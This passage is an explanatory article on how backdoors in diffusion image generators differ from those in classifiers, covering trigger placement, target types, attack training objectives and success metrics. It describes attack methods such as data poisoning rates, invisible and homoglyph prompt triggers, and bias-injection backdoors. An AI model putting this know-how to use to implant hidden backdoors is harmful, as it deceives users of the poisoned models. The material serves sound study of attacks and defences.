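# How Backdoors in Image Generators Differ from Backdoors in Classifiers: Targets, Measurement and Defence

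## What a backdoor is in a classifier and in an image generator

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden behaviour that an attacker has deliberately built in. When an input contains the attacker's secret signal, called the trigger, the model produces an output the attacker chose, called the target. On clean inputs, which lack the trigger, the model works as its users expect. Researchers first studied backdoors in image classifiers, which give a picture one label from a fixed list, and later in image generators, mainly diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion. A generator returns a picture, which may match the target only partly or in a way that viewers would dispute, so much that is exact about backdoors in classifiers is inexact in generators.

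### The classifier case

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, described the attack in the form that most later work has kept. To attack a network that reads handwritten digits, they copied some of the training images, brightened a single pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, gave the copies the label they wanted, and trained the network on originals and copies together. They did this for all 90 ways of mislabelling one digit as another. The resulting networks had error rates on unaltered digits at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a normally trained network, but returned the attacker's label for at least 99.9% of digits with the bright pixel.

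Such a network behaves like two networks, one that classifies the digit and one that detects the pixel, with a switch at the end that selects the output. An attacker could not deliver two networks, because the user specifies the architecture and would notice the extra one. Instead, the attacker poisons the training data, which puts the same behaviour into the weights of the single network the user asked for.

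The better-known experiment used American traffic signs. The trigger was a sticker the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of a stop sign, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. The target was the label "speed limit". The model labelled between 90.3% and 94.2% of the stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs, depending on the design. Gu and his co-authors also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

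A backdoor differs from an adversarial example, which is a small change to an input that fools a model that has not been tampered with. To make an adversarial example, an attacker has to search for a change that works. A backdoor attacker can choose any trigger, because they tamper with the model before the user gets it.

### Two numbers, both found by counting

Two figures describe a classifier backdoor. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images that receive the target label, and clean accuracy is the share of untouched images that receive their correct label. *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (2026) writes them as probabilities. If ŷ(x) is the label the model gives to image x, y the true label, y_t the target label and T(x) the image with the trigger added, then

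- clean accuracy = P[ŷ(x) = y]
- ASR = P[ŷ(T(x)) = y_t], taken only over images with y ≠ y_t.

Suppose a tester stamps the trigger on 1,000 test images from outside the target class, and the model gives 970 of them the target label. The ASR is then 97.0%. Suppose also that the model's clean accuracy is 93.6%, compared with 94.0% for the same network without the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes with 10,000 test images, that drop would mean forty extra mistakes. The benchmark *BackdoorBench* (2024) lists 93.65% as the normal accuracy of one common network on CIFAR-10, so a user who measured 93.6% would have no reason to look further.

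The condition y ≠ y_t excludes images of the target class, most of which a model with no backdoor would give the target label anyway. If a tester stamped equal numbers of images from all ten classes and counted every one, a harmless model would score an ASR of around 10%. Even with the condition, a harmless model can score above zero. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, trained a network on entirely correct labels and then showed it triggered images. It labelled 6.1% of the dogs as cats, because it sometimes confuses the two, but only 0.1% of the trucks as deer. An ASR of 6% could therefore mean a weak backdoor or none at all, depending on the pair of classes.

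Computing either figure requires no human judgement. The output and the target both come from the same short list of labels, so a program can check whether they match. Two laboratories with the same weights and the same stamped images will get the same count. People do exercise judgement before scoring, when they label the test set and decide which images to stamp.

Even an objective measure such as average accuracy can obscure a large drop in one class. With the bomb sticker as the trigger, the traffic-sign model's average accuracy on clean images fell from 90.0% to 87.1%, which Gu and colleagues call comparable. Their per-class results show that accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. Anyone who has the labels can find this drop by breaking the average down by class, which again requires only counting.

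### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Diffusion models learn by removing noise. In the version that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, made standard, a training program takes a real image x₀ and mixes in random noise ε:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The number ᾱₜ shrinks from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step t goes from 1 to 1,000, so almost nothing of the image remains at the last step. The program gives the noisy image and the step number to a neural network, which predicts the noise. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted noise and the added noise.

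Generation reverses this process, starting from an array of random noise. At each step, the network predicts the noise in the array, and the program removes part of the predicted noise and adds a little fresh noise. The original design uses 1,000 steps. Ho and colleagues found that large features of the picture appear first and details last. Truong, Dang and Le (2024) explain in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* that later samplers skip steps, which makes them faster but lowers quality somewhat.

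*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design behind Stable Diffusion, which differs from the generators described so far in two ways. It denoises a compressed version of the image and expands the result to full size in a single pass at the end, which saves a great deal of computing. It also accepts a text prompt. A text encoder turns each token of the prompt (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, and cross-attention layers feed those vectors into the denoising network.

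In a cross-attention layer each position in the image yields a query vector, and each token yields a key vector and a value vector. Stacked into matrices Q and K, the queries and keys give a table of weights

M = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

where d is the length of the vectors and the softmax makes each position's weights add up to one. Each position then receives an average of the tokens' values under those weights. A position whose query resembles the key for "bear" takes in mostly what the encoder has attached to "bear".

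Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, showed that these weights help determine an image's layout. They generated a picture of a lemon cake, then changed the prompt to other kinds of cake while keeping the random seed, the number that fixes the starting noise. The new pictures had a completely different structure. When they also copied over the weights from the first picture, the new cakes kept its layout. The weights for one token can be mapped onto the image to show where that token had influence, and *What the DAAM* (2022) combines such maps into a heat map for each word. These maps are useful evidence, but *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) cautions against treating them as outlines of objects. They matter for backdoors because a trigger word has to act through the same layers, and *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*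 (2026) uses this fact to build a detector.

A text-to-image system therefore combines parts that often come from different developers. The text encoder may be pretrained and stay frozen while the denoiser is trained, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). Stable Diffusion 1.5 has one text encoder. *Tuning Just Enough* (2026) studies backdoors in Stable Diffusion 3, which has several.

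### Where the trigger enters, and who plants the backdoor

An image classifier's only input is the image, so the trigger must be in the image. A text-to-image model takes two inputs, the starting noise and the prompt.

Chou, Chen and Ho (2022), in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, put the trigger in the starting noise. They trained a face generator with no text input. It produced faces from ordinary noise, but when a faint pair of eyeglasses was added to the noise, the same denoising procedure produced one particular picture of a cat. This kind of trigger suits an attacker who controls the starting noise, or who can supply the initial image when the model's job is to repair or complete one, but an attacker who can only type prompts can't use it.

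Prompt triggers require less of the attacker. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) uses test attacks whose triggers include a Cyrillic "o" that looks just like the Latin letter, an invisible zero-width character, the sentence "I like this photo." and the phrase "beautiful cat". An innocent user might well type either of the last two and activate the backdoor with no attacker present.

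The part of the model that holds the backdoor need not be the part where the trigger enters. *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) describes the two main options for prompt triggers. One attack retrains only the text encoder, so that a triggered prompt gets nearly the same vectors as a prompt chosen by the attacker. The unmodified denoiser then generates an image from those vectors as usual. Another attack retrains the denoiser and leaves the text encoder unchanged. Checking only one of these parts can therefore miss a backdoor in the other.

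Gu and colleagues considered a backdoor planted by the trainer, who supplies the model to a user either to order or through a public repository. The user does not fully trust the trainer, so they measure the model's accuracy on a private set of images and accept it only if it reaches an agreed level. All those images are clean, so a backdoored model with good clean accuracy passes. Chou and colleagues kept this arrangement for generators but changed the test. Their user downloads a diffusion model, computes the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones, and accepts the model if the score is about as good as advertised.

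An attacker who supplies the weights can alter the training data, the training objective or the weights themselves, and need not train a model from scratch. Chou and his co-authors implanted their backdoor by fine-tuning a clean public model for a few epochs, or passes through the training data. People also download public models, adapt them and publish the results, and each of them could add a backdoor. *Awakening the Hydra* points out that earlier attacks on text-to-image models generally assume a single attacker and a release that never changes afterwards. Those assumptions look optimistic for models that several people have adapted and republished.

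A supplier of training data has less power because someone else runs the training. Such a supplier could not carry out the eyeglasses attack, which changes the noising process as well as the data. Still, Truong and colleagues list poisoned data from open sources and tampered public models as the two main ways to introduce a backdoor, and the classifier literature suggests that a little access can be enough. Dey and Islam reproduced an attack called FLIP, in which the attacker supplies only labels. Changing 3% of the CIFAR-10 training labels produced a classifier that assigned the attacker's label to 99.7% of triggered images from one class, while clean accuracy fell by about three points.

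### The same two questions asked of a generator

An attacker has the same two aims with an image generator as with a classifier. The backdoor should work when the trigger is present, and the model should otherwise seem normal. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for diffusion models, calls the first aim "specificity" and the second "utility". It is difficult to tell whether an attacker has achieved either.

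*SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate defences, defines attack success rate (ASR) as the number of backdoor activations divided by the number of triggered inputs. This definition also works for generators, provided someone can say what counts as an activation. If the target is one fixed picture, a program can at least measure how far each output is from it. But the target may also be an object, a patch or a style. Suppose the trigger should turn dogs into cats, and the prompt is "a dog on a red sofa by a window". The output shows an animal with a cat's ears and a dog's muzzle on a red sofa, but no window. The payload, the part of the output that carries the target, is arguably there. One tester might score this as a success, another as a failure, and a third as a success that damaged the rest of the picture. For 1,000 such images, the ASR depends on who or what judges them and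 on the instructions the judge gets.

Clean accuracy has no direct equivalent for image generators either, because a prompt has no single correct picture. Hertz and colleagues note that the same prompt with two random seeds gives drastically different images, and both may be perfectly good. Lin and colleagues define utility as how closely the backdoored model's output matches the clean model's when both are given the same prompt and noise. An attacker can optimise for this because they have the clean model. A user who downloaded the backdoored model may have no clean copy, and even with one, a different picture is not necessarily worse. An evaluator can report that a backdoored classifier makes 40 extra mistakes in 10,000, but would have to define a mistake before reporting a similar figure for a generator.

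## What the attacker asks for: from one label to a set of images

To count an attacker's successes, an evaluator needs to know exactly what the attacker wanted. One label is enough to specify this for a classifier, but an attacker targeting a generator may want one particular picture, any picture from a large set, or a change in how often something appears. In *The Devil is in the GAN*, Rawat, Levacher and Sinn (2021) defined the attacker's goal broadly enough to cover all of these, a year before Chou and colleagues attacked a diffusion model.

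They worked mainly on generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of image generator. A GAN's generator network turns a list of random numbers into a picture in a single pass. During training, a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the generator's pictures from real ones, while the generator learns to make pictures that the discriminator classifies as real.

### Two objectives

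A GAN's user draws the random input from a standard distribution, P_sample, and gets pictures that follow the distribution of the training data, P_data. The attacker chooses two further distributions, P_trigger over inputs and P_target over pictures. The attacker wants a backdoored generator G* that meets two objectives:

- target fidelity: if Z* ~ P_trigger, then G*(Z*) ~ P_target
- attack stealth: if Z ~ P_sample, then G*(Z) ~ P_data

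The sign ~ means "follows the distribution". Rawat and colleagues give the example of a generator that draws handwritten digits from ordinary inputs and a coloured icon of a devil's face from trigger inputs.

A classifier's target label is a special case in which P_target puts all its probability on one label, y_t, from a short list. Fidelity then means that every triggered image gets the label y_t, which is an ASR of 100%. If the attack falls short, the ASR alone gives the distance between the outputs and the target. A common measure of the distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event, and here it equals 1 − ASR. If 970 of 1,000 triggered images get the target label, the distance is 0.03. No single count can measure this distance for a target made up of many pictures, because the outputs could all belong to the set and still cover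 only a small part of it.

Stealth also has a different meaning for generators. A backdoored classifier must still give each clean image its correct label, but a backdoored generator only has to produce the right collection of pictures, since no picture is the correct answer to a given list of random numbers. It could produce different faces from the clean model's when given the same inputs and still meet the stealth objective perfectly. However, it would score badly on the utility measure of Lin and colleagues, which compares the two models' outputs one by one.

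Rawat and colleagues turn the objectives into a single training loss, L_stealth + λ · L_fidelity, where a larger λ gives the target more weight. The fidelity part is the average squared distance between the picture G* makes from a trigger input and the picture the attacker has assigned to that input. With one trigger and one target picture it reduces to

L_fidelity = ‖G*(z_trigger) − x_target‖²

A GAN's training pictures come without inputs, so the attacker has to assign pictures to inputs explicitly. Gu and colleagues could backdoor a classifier just by adding stamped images with false labels, because each training image was already paired with a label. When Rawat and colleagues mixed target pictures into a GAN's training set, those pictures had to make up at least 10% of the set to get reasonable fidelity. The attack was also poorly hidden, because in theory such a generator produces target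 pictures for every user about as often as they appear in the training set.

### How many triggers, and how rare

The first of two conditions that an attacker must meet, according to Rawat and colleagues' Proposition 1, is that there are at least as many possible trigger inputs as possible target pictures. A GAN's generator always makes the same picture from the same input, so each trigger input can produce only one target picture, such as a particular devil's face. An attacker who wants an unlimited number of different pictures therefore needs an unlimited number of trigger inputs, whereas one is enough to make a classifier output a single target label.

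A single trigger pattern can be enough to produce a set of different images, because the rest of the input can vary. *BAAAN* (Salem, Sautter and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first backdoor attacks on GANs and on autoencoders (networks that compress an image and reconstruct it). Its GAN trigger set the last number in the random input to −100 and left the others random, so each new draw of those numbers gave a different picture. A trigger word in a text-to-image prompt works in much the same way, because the starting noise varies from one picture to the next.

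The proposition's other condition is that ordinary sampling must have zero probability of producing a trigger input. It applies when the target lies wholly outside the normal data, as a devil's face does among digits. If one ordinary input in 10,000 were a trigger, one ordinary output in 10,000 would be a devil's face, which P_data never contains, and the generator would fail the stealth objective. A classifier's attacker faces no such condition, because the target label is always one that the model already gives to some clean images.

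*TooBad* (2026) describes the same difference in diffusion models. A clean model has a negligible probability of producing the attacker's target, and backdoor training gradually widens the range of images the model can produce until it includes the target. Some triggers move outputs nearer the target even before training, and starting from a trigger optimised to do this cut the time needed to implant the backdoor by an order of magnitude. The distance between the target and the model's existing outputs therefore affects how long the attack takes.

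Under a continuous distribution such as the normal, every single point has zero probability but can still be drawn. In their main experiments, Rawat and colleagues drew their trigger from P_sample itself, as a list of 100 random numbers that another user would essentially never draw. An attacker who knew the victim's random seed could work out which inputs the victim would draw and choose one as the trigger. The attacker could even set the seed in sample code published with the model. Rawat and colleagues add that the attack may harm the victim even if the attacker doesn't know the seed, because a compliance officer who learned that a model could produce illegal images would probably shut it down.

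The condition holds only for perfect stealth, and a real attack can be slightly less stealthy than that. Rawat and colleagues also prove that, under fairly common conditions, a generator must produce some abnormal outputs for ordinary inputs close to the trigger.

Proposition 1 deals with random inputs, but the same reasoning applies to prompts if "ordinary sampling" includes whatever users type. Ordinary users almost never type an invisible zero-width character, but they do type phrases like "beautiful cat". If that phrase produced a fixed picture of something else, they would soon see it. An attacker who wants a common phrase as the trigger therefore has a reason to choose a target that looks like a normal response to the prompt.

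### Five kinds of target for one prompt

Salem and colleagues had already used a target other than a fixed image in their work on autoencoders. In one experiment, a coloured square in the corner of the input made the autoencoder return a fixed image. In another, it returned the inverse of the user's image, like a photographic negative. The second target was a rule for changing the output, so each input had its own target image.

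Most targets in text-to-image models are also rules. Lin and colleagues count five types of target in diffusion models and one in classifiers. The table applies all five to "three black dogs", an example prompt from the benchmark, with a trigger added. The logo, objects and style in the table are only illustrative.

| Target type | What the attacker wants | A successful output | What survives of the prompt |
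|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed image | One chosen picture, whatever the prompt | The attacker's picture of a cartoon character | Nothing |
| Patch | A small chosen image in part of the picture | Three black dogs with a logo in one corner | Everything the patch does not cover |
| Added object | Something the user did not mention | Three black dogs and a handbag | Everything |
| Replaced object | One thing in place of another | Three black cats | The number and the colour |
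| Added style | A different manner of depiction | Three black dogs in a black-and-white photograph | Everything |

The fixed image is the closest of the five to a classifier's label, because P_target is a single point that stays the same for every prompt. With a patch, some pixels are fixed and the rest depend on the prompt. An added or replaced object fixes no pixels, since a handbag, for example, can have any design and appear anywhere. When the target is a black-and-white picture, two successful outputs may share only the absence of colour.

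For these four types, P_target has to depend on the prompt. The attacker wants the pictures that the clean model would have made for "three black dogs", changed in one respect. If the change is from dogs to cats, the three cats could keep the dogs' poses and background or sit in a new scene. Both outputs show the target, and only the attacker knows whether the rest of the picture was also meant to stay the same.

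### One training objective for all five

Lin and colleagues bring the published attacks under one training objective, which has three parts. In outline:

L = L_text + L_noise + L_normal

L_text covers triggers in the prompt. The training program gives the model a triggered prompt with ordinary noise and penalises it for moving towards anything other than the target. To replace dogs with cats, for example, an attacker can train the model to respond to "three black dogs" with the trigger added as a clean model responds to "three black cats".

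L_noise covers triggers in the starting noise. The program mixes the trigger into the noise it adds to target pictures, so the model learns to turn triggered noise back into the target. An attack that uses only one kind of trigger needs only one of these two parts.

L_normal keeps the model's behaviour on clean prompts and clean noise close to the clean model's. Without it, always producing the target might be the easiest way to reduce the other penalties. L_normal has the same role as L_stealth in the loss of Rawat and colleagues, and L_text and L_noise together have the role of L_fidelity.

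The five target types differ only in what the model learns to move towards. If the attacker trains on pictures of three black cats, the number and colour are part of the target, but training on assorted pictures of single cats does not teach the model to keep either. The attacker therefore partly decides how much of a prompt survives a successful attack, and an evaluator who does not know that decision may mistake a loose target for a failed attack.

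### Targets that are whole classes

*TrojDiff* (Chen, Song and Li, 2023) attacks diffusion models that take no text, and its three targets follow Rawat and colleagues' definition more closely. The target can be any image from a class the model already generates (horses, for a model trained on CIFAR-10), any image from a class it does not generate (handwritten eights), or one particular image (a picture of Mickey Mouse).

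Their attack shows how a trigger in the noise can lead to any of these. In the triggered case, Chen and colleagues replaced the pure noise ε of ordinary training with a blend of noise and a trigger image δ:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · (γε + (1 − γ)δ)

At the last step, the model's input is therefore little more than a noisy version of δ. The experiments used a picture of Hello Kitty for δ and set γ to 0.6, so the trigger made up 40% of the blend. x₀ is a different member of the class each time if the target is a class, and always the same picture if the target is a single image.

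In another version, the trigger was a white square in the corner of the noise. Chen and colleagues found that the square had to contain a little noise. When they made it pure white, the share of outputs that matched the handwritten eights fell from 75.3% to 40.1%, and a grey patch appeared in the corner of the pictures. They explain that the model cannot turn the same fixed pixels into varied outputs. This resembles the first part of Proposition 1, but it is not a clean test of it, because the pure white square also made the single-image attack much less accurate, even though that attack doesn't require varied outputs.

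Scoring the single-image attack only requires comparing pixels. For the class targets, Chen and colleagues generated 10,000 pictures and computed two figures. The ASR is the share of pictures that a separate classifier assigns to the target class, and attack precision is the share that falls within the range covered by real members of that class. They also computed both for real test images, which gives a sensible comparison.

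| Target, standard sampler | Images scored | Attack precision | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horses (CIFAR-10) | Real test images | 73.2% | 90.0% |
| Horses (CIFAR-10) | Hello Kitty trigger | 79.0% | 90.1% |
| Horses (CIFAR-10) | White square trigger | 72.7% | 79.3% |
| Smiling, made-up faces with open mouths (CelebA) | Real test images | 71.9% | 89.6% |
| Smiling, made-up faces with open mouths (CelebA) | Hello Kitty trigger | 84.7% | 96.9% |

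An attack success rate (ASR) of 90% means something different for an image generator than for a classifier, because it also depends on the accuracy of the judge that labels the images. The judge correctly labels only 90.0% of real horses, so an attack that drew a perfect horse every time would score about 90%. The Hello Kitty attack on CIFAR-10 scored as well as real photographs.

The faces scored higher than real ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that the generated faces are closer to the training images than the test images are. The model may instead have generated mostly typical faces and left out the unusual ones that the judge gets wrong. Neither figure can distinguish these explanations, because neither measures how much of the class the outputs cover. A model that generated the same convincing horse 10,000 times could score 100% on both and still be far from the target distribution.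 Chen and colleagues measured coverage, which they call recall, for clean outputs but reported no such figure for triggered ones.

The two figures can also diverge. With a faster sampler, the classifier accepted an average of 98.2% of the outputs intended as eights, only slightly below the 99.4% for real eights. The outputs' attack precision was 65.0%, against 77.0% for real eights. The classifier evidently accepted many pictures that did not look much like real eights.

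### A normal image in the wrong place

The horse target is a difficult case for the definition because a model trained on CIFAR-10 should generate horses about a tenth of the time anyway, so no single output reveals the attack. Chen and colleagues trained the attack on horse images from the model's own training set, so they needed no outside images.

The clean model also comes close to meeting the definition, because it draws horses from some ordinary noise inputs. If an evaluator collected those inputs afterwards and called them P_trigger, the clean model would satisfy both objectives, since it would draw horses from P_trigger and the usual mixture from ordinary noise. The definition excludes this case only because the attacker specifies P_trigger first and then makes the model respond to it.

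The second part of Proposition 1 does not apply to the horses either. Even if triggers appeared in ordinary sampling, the model could offset the extra horses by generating fewer from other inputs, and the overall mixture would stay correct.

*TEMPO-Diffusion* (Aiken, Branco and colleagues, 2026) uses this freedom. It argues that a noise trigger has little practical value if the attacker cannot access the noise on a victim's machine, so a realistic backdoor has to activate by itself at a rate the attacker controls. The generator produces pictures, including traffic signs, of whichever class the user requests. The attacker chooses a victim class and a pool of target pictures from another class, and may add a small patch in one of several places. For every other class, training pairs the trigger with normal pictures, so it has no effect there.

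Whether such a target lies inside the normal data depends on which images it is compared with. Suppose a user asks for stop signs and occasionally gets a speed-limit sign. A speed-limit sign is normal among all the pictures the model generates, so the zero-probability condition does not apply. But it should never appear when the prompt is "stop sign", so each one breaches stealth. Aiken and colleagues accept a limited number of breaches because they assume the user is generating thousands of signs to train another model and is unlikely to inspect them all.

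A classifier backdoor always works by making the model assign a valid label, such as "speed limit", to an image it doesn't fit. The mistake is easy to find because a classifier's test set includes the correct label for each image. A generator that takes no class or prompt has no such record. If it draws a horse from random noise, there is no correct output to compare the horse with.

### Targets that contradict the prompt

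A prompt partly specifies what the correct image should show. Lin and colleagues distinguish targets that conflict with the prompt, such as a cat in place of a dog, from targets that do not, such as a black-and-white style. The model has to ignore the word "dog" to draw a cat, but it can draw three black dogs in black and white while following both the whole prompt and the trigger.

A perfect attack with a style target could preserve every requested detail, but one that replaces an object has to remove at least one. A score for how well the picture matches the original prompt should therefore fall as an object-replacement attack gets better, and treating that fall as damage to the model would penalise the attack for succeeding. This is why the preservation rate covers only the prompt's other content, which here is the number and colour of the animals.

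The same target can conflict with one prompt and not with another. A black-and-white image can match "three black dogs", but it loses the brown in "three brown dogs". Adding a handbag doesn't contradict "three black dogs", but adding a fourth black dog makes the number wrong. A fixed picture of a cat conflicts with almost any prompt that doesn't happen to describe it. Averaging results over many prompts can therefore mix cases where the attack had to override the user's request with cases where it didn't.

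A classifier's ASR avoids this mixture because the condition y ≠ y_t limits it to images whose correct label contradicts the target label. A similar rule for generators would exclude prompts that already specify the target, such as "a black-and-white photograph of three dogs". It would still include cases where a target style doesn't contradict the prompt, and classifiers have no equivalent of these.

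### Targets that change only how often something appears

Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2024), in *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models*, chose targets that fit the prompt and look natural. In one attack, the trigger was the words "doctor" and "reading" together, and the target was a dark-skinned doctor. A user who asks for a doctor reading a chart still gets an image that matches the request. The clean model also draws dark-skinned doctors, but less often.

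Naseh and colleagues wrote 300 test prompts for each attack and generated 20 pictures for each prompt. They then used a vision-language model to judge how many of the 6,000 pictures had the chosen feature.

| Trigger words | Feature | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "doctor" + "reading" | Dark-skinned doctor | 18.2% | 80.8% |
| "president" + "writing" | Bald president in a red tie | 12.0% | 64.6% |
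| "Chinese" + "eating" | Old person | 43.9% | 68.8% |

Rawat and colleagues' definition can cover this kind of attack, with P_target and P_data containing the same pictures in different proportions. One of their own examples is a generator trained on data with the bias removed, whose trigger brings back a bias against a disadvantaged group. But the definition no longer gives a way to call any single picture a success. About 18 in every 100 doctors would have had dark skin anyway, and a single picture doesn't show whether the backdoor was responsible. The evidence is the difference between the rates, which is 62.6 percentage points for the doctors. Reporting 80.8% as the ASR would credit the attack with pictures that the clean model would produce anyway. In the last row of the table, such pictures would make up well over half of the total.

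A higher rate is not always better for the attacker. Naseh and colleagues assume that users are more likely to notice a feature that appears nearly every time, so their attacker wants the rate to rise clearly but stay well below 100%. If the intended rate were 60%, a model that showed the feature in every picture would have a perfect ASR but poor fidelity. Depending on the test prompts, the same backdoor can also seem to make a feature more common or to make it appear every time. When Naseh and colleagues used the single prompt "a photo of a doctor reading a book", all 1,000 pictures showed a dark-skinned doctor, compared with 80.8% over the 300 varied prompts.

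*Combinational Backdoor Attack against Customized Text-to-Image Models* (2024) describes an attack with a fixed outcome. When a prompt contains the trigger word "doctor", the backdoored model consistently draws a white male doctor. The evaluation used a vision-language model to classify whether the doctor in each of 100 images was white. It did not check the doctor's sex, so an image of a white woman would count as a success even though the target was a white man.

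A target can be even vaguer. *Implicit Bias Injection Attacks against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes an attack that makes pictures more negative in mood without targeting a particular object or style. Depending on the prompt, the change may appear in a face, a posture, the lighting or the surroundings. The judge compared each altered picture with the original and answered whether it was more negative, more positive or the same. The share of "more negative" answers rose from 14.4% to 82.2%. Because the target is a direction of change, a picture can count as a success only when compared with the original, which an ordinary user would never have seen.

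## Measuring success when the target is one fixed image

When the target is one fixed picture, an evaluator who has that picture can use a program to compare it with each output, without a human or AI judge. The comparison gives a distance rather than a yes or no, so the evaluator can report the average distance, or choose a cut-off and count the outputs below it. These two figures can rank the same results in opposite orders.

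### Two ways to compare pictures

The simpler measure is the mean squared error (MSE). If y is the target, ŷ the output and N the number of values in each picture (three per pixel in a colour image), then

MSE(y, ŷ) = (1/N) · Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

Suppose the values run from 0 to 1. An exact copy scores 0, and a black picture compared with a white one scores 1. An output that is off by 0.1 in every value scores 0.01. An output that is exact in 90% of its values and off by 1 in the rest has the same average error but scores 0.1, because squaring gives large errors more weight.

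The structural similarity index measure (SSIM) compares small windows at the same position in the two pictures. *BadRSSD* (2026), which presents a backdoor attack on self-supervised diffusion models, describes it as a comparison of luminance, contrast and structure. For one window, the usual formula is

SSIM(y, ŷ) = [(2μ_y μ_ŷ + C₁)(2σ_yŷ + C₂)] / [(μ_y² + μ_ŷ² + C₁)(σ_y² + σ_ŷ² + C₂)]

Here μ is the mean brightness of the window, σ² its variance, and σ_yŷ the covariance between the two windows. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the formula stable when a window is nearly black or nearly uniform. The program averages the result over all windows. Identical pictures score 1 and unrelated ones score near 0. A photographic negative of the target can score below 0 because the covariance can be negative, although *BadRSSD* gives the range as 0 to 1.

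### Turning a distance into a success rate

To get an ASR, the evaluator picks a threshold φ and counts an output as a success if its MSE is smaller, as *VillanDiffusion* (2023) proposes. For n triggered outputs,

ASR(φ) = (number of outputs with MSE(y, ŷ) < φ) / n

Suppose Model A reproduces the target exactly in 95 of 100 outputs, and the other five each have an MSE of 0.3. Model B never reproduces the target exactly, but each of its outputs has an MSE of 0.015.

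| | Mean MSE | ASR at φ = 0.01 | ASR at φ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.015 | 95% | 95% |
| Model B | 0.015 | 0% | 100% |

The difference between the models shows in the ASR but not in the mean. Whether the ASR makes B a complete failure or the better attack depends on φ. An MSE of 0.015 is equivalent to an error of about 0.12 in every value, and most viewers would probably still recognise the picture. An attacker who wants a recognisable picture would therefore prefer B, and one who needs an exact copy would prefer A.

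A mean MSE is also less reliable when it is taken over few outputs. Wang and Kantarcioglu (2024), in *How to Backdoor Consistency Models?*, attacked consistency models, which can generate an image in one step, and averaged the MSE over 64 outputs. A sample of 64 outputs from Model A could plausibly contain one failure or six, giving a mean MSE of 0.005 or 0.028.

### What the averages show, and what they hide

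Chou and colleagues reported averages over 10,000 triggered outputs. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a public CIFAR-10 model for 50 epochs. The trigger was a grey box in the starting noise, and the target was a fixed picture they call "corner". They varied the poison rate, the share of training images that the attacker alters.

| Poison rate | Mean MSE | Mean SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (clean model) | 0.106 | 0.001 |
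| 5% | 0.053 | 0.420 |
| 10% | 0.0026 | 0.964 |
| 20% | 0.00015 | 0.996 |

At 20%, the copies are almost perfect by either measure. The 5% row is harder to interpret. Its MSE is half the clean model's, which could mean that the backdoored model drew the target perfectly half the time and otherwise did no better than the clean model, or that it drew a poor copy every time. An exactly even split of the first kind would give a mean SSIM of about 0.50, and the reported value is a little lower, at 0.42, so that split did not occur. But the two averages still cannot show how many of the outputs were good copies.

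Chou and colleagues conclude that a 5% poison rate is enough for an effective backdoor in most of their settings, but their fine-tuning results seem to give that conclusion weak support. Across two triggers with five targets each, the ten mean MSEs ranged from 0.051 to 0.166 at a 5% poison rate, and all fell below 0.01 at 10%. A model trained from scratch at 5% did reproduce the "corner" target almost perfectly, with an MSE of 0.00005, but this took 400 epochs.

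The mean is useful for tracking an attack as the model learns it. In a run with the same trigger and target at a 20% poison rate, the MSE fell from 0.076 after 10 epochs to 0.039 after 20, 0.005 after 30 and 0.0002 after 50. A success count at a single threshold could miss much of this progress, since outputs can get much closer to the target without meeting the threshold.

Lin and colleagues used mean MSE to compare five attacks that all had a picture of a cat as the target. BadDiffusion is the attack by Chou and colleagues, TrojDiff is by Chen and colleagues, and InviBackdoor uses a trigger designed to be invisible. VillanCond is the version of VillanDiffusion for text prompts.

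| Attack | Model attacked | Poison rate | Mean MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| VillanCond | Stable Diffusion, trained on captioned faces | 100% | 0.001 |
| BadDiffusion | CIFAR-10 model without text | 10% | 0.020 |
| VillanDiffusion | CIFAR-10 model without text | 10% | 0.030 |
| TrojDiff | CIFAR-10 model without text | 10% | 0.070 |
| InviBackdoor | CIFAR-10 model without text | 10% | 0.095 |

VillanCond's result is hard to compare with the others because its model, data and poison rate were all different. Among the other four, the highest mean is nearly five times the lowest. The means do not establish Lin and colleagues' judgement that the attacks generally perform well and at a similar level, though it may be right. A mean of 0.095, for example, could come from an attack that usually works but sometimes fails badly, or from one that never produces a good copy.

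### Counting matches in 2026

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DiffSafeMerge*, reported both kinds of figure. They studied merging two public diffusion models when at least one contains a backdoor. They counted a triggered output as a success if its MSE was below 0.05. For their own merging method, they used three random seeds, with 1,024 triggered outputs per seed for CIFAR-10 and 256 for CelebA-HQ, a set of larger face pictures.

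They also gave a 95% Wilson interval for each success rate, which is a range of underlying rates that are reasonably compatible with the count. This matters most when the count is zero, since a backdoor that works once in 5,000 tries would usually produce no successes in 1,000. With no successes in n outputs, the top of the interval is

z² / (n + z²), where z = 1.96

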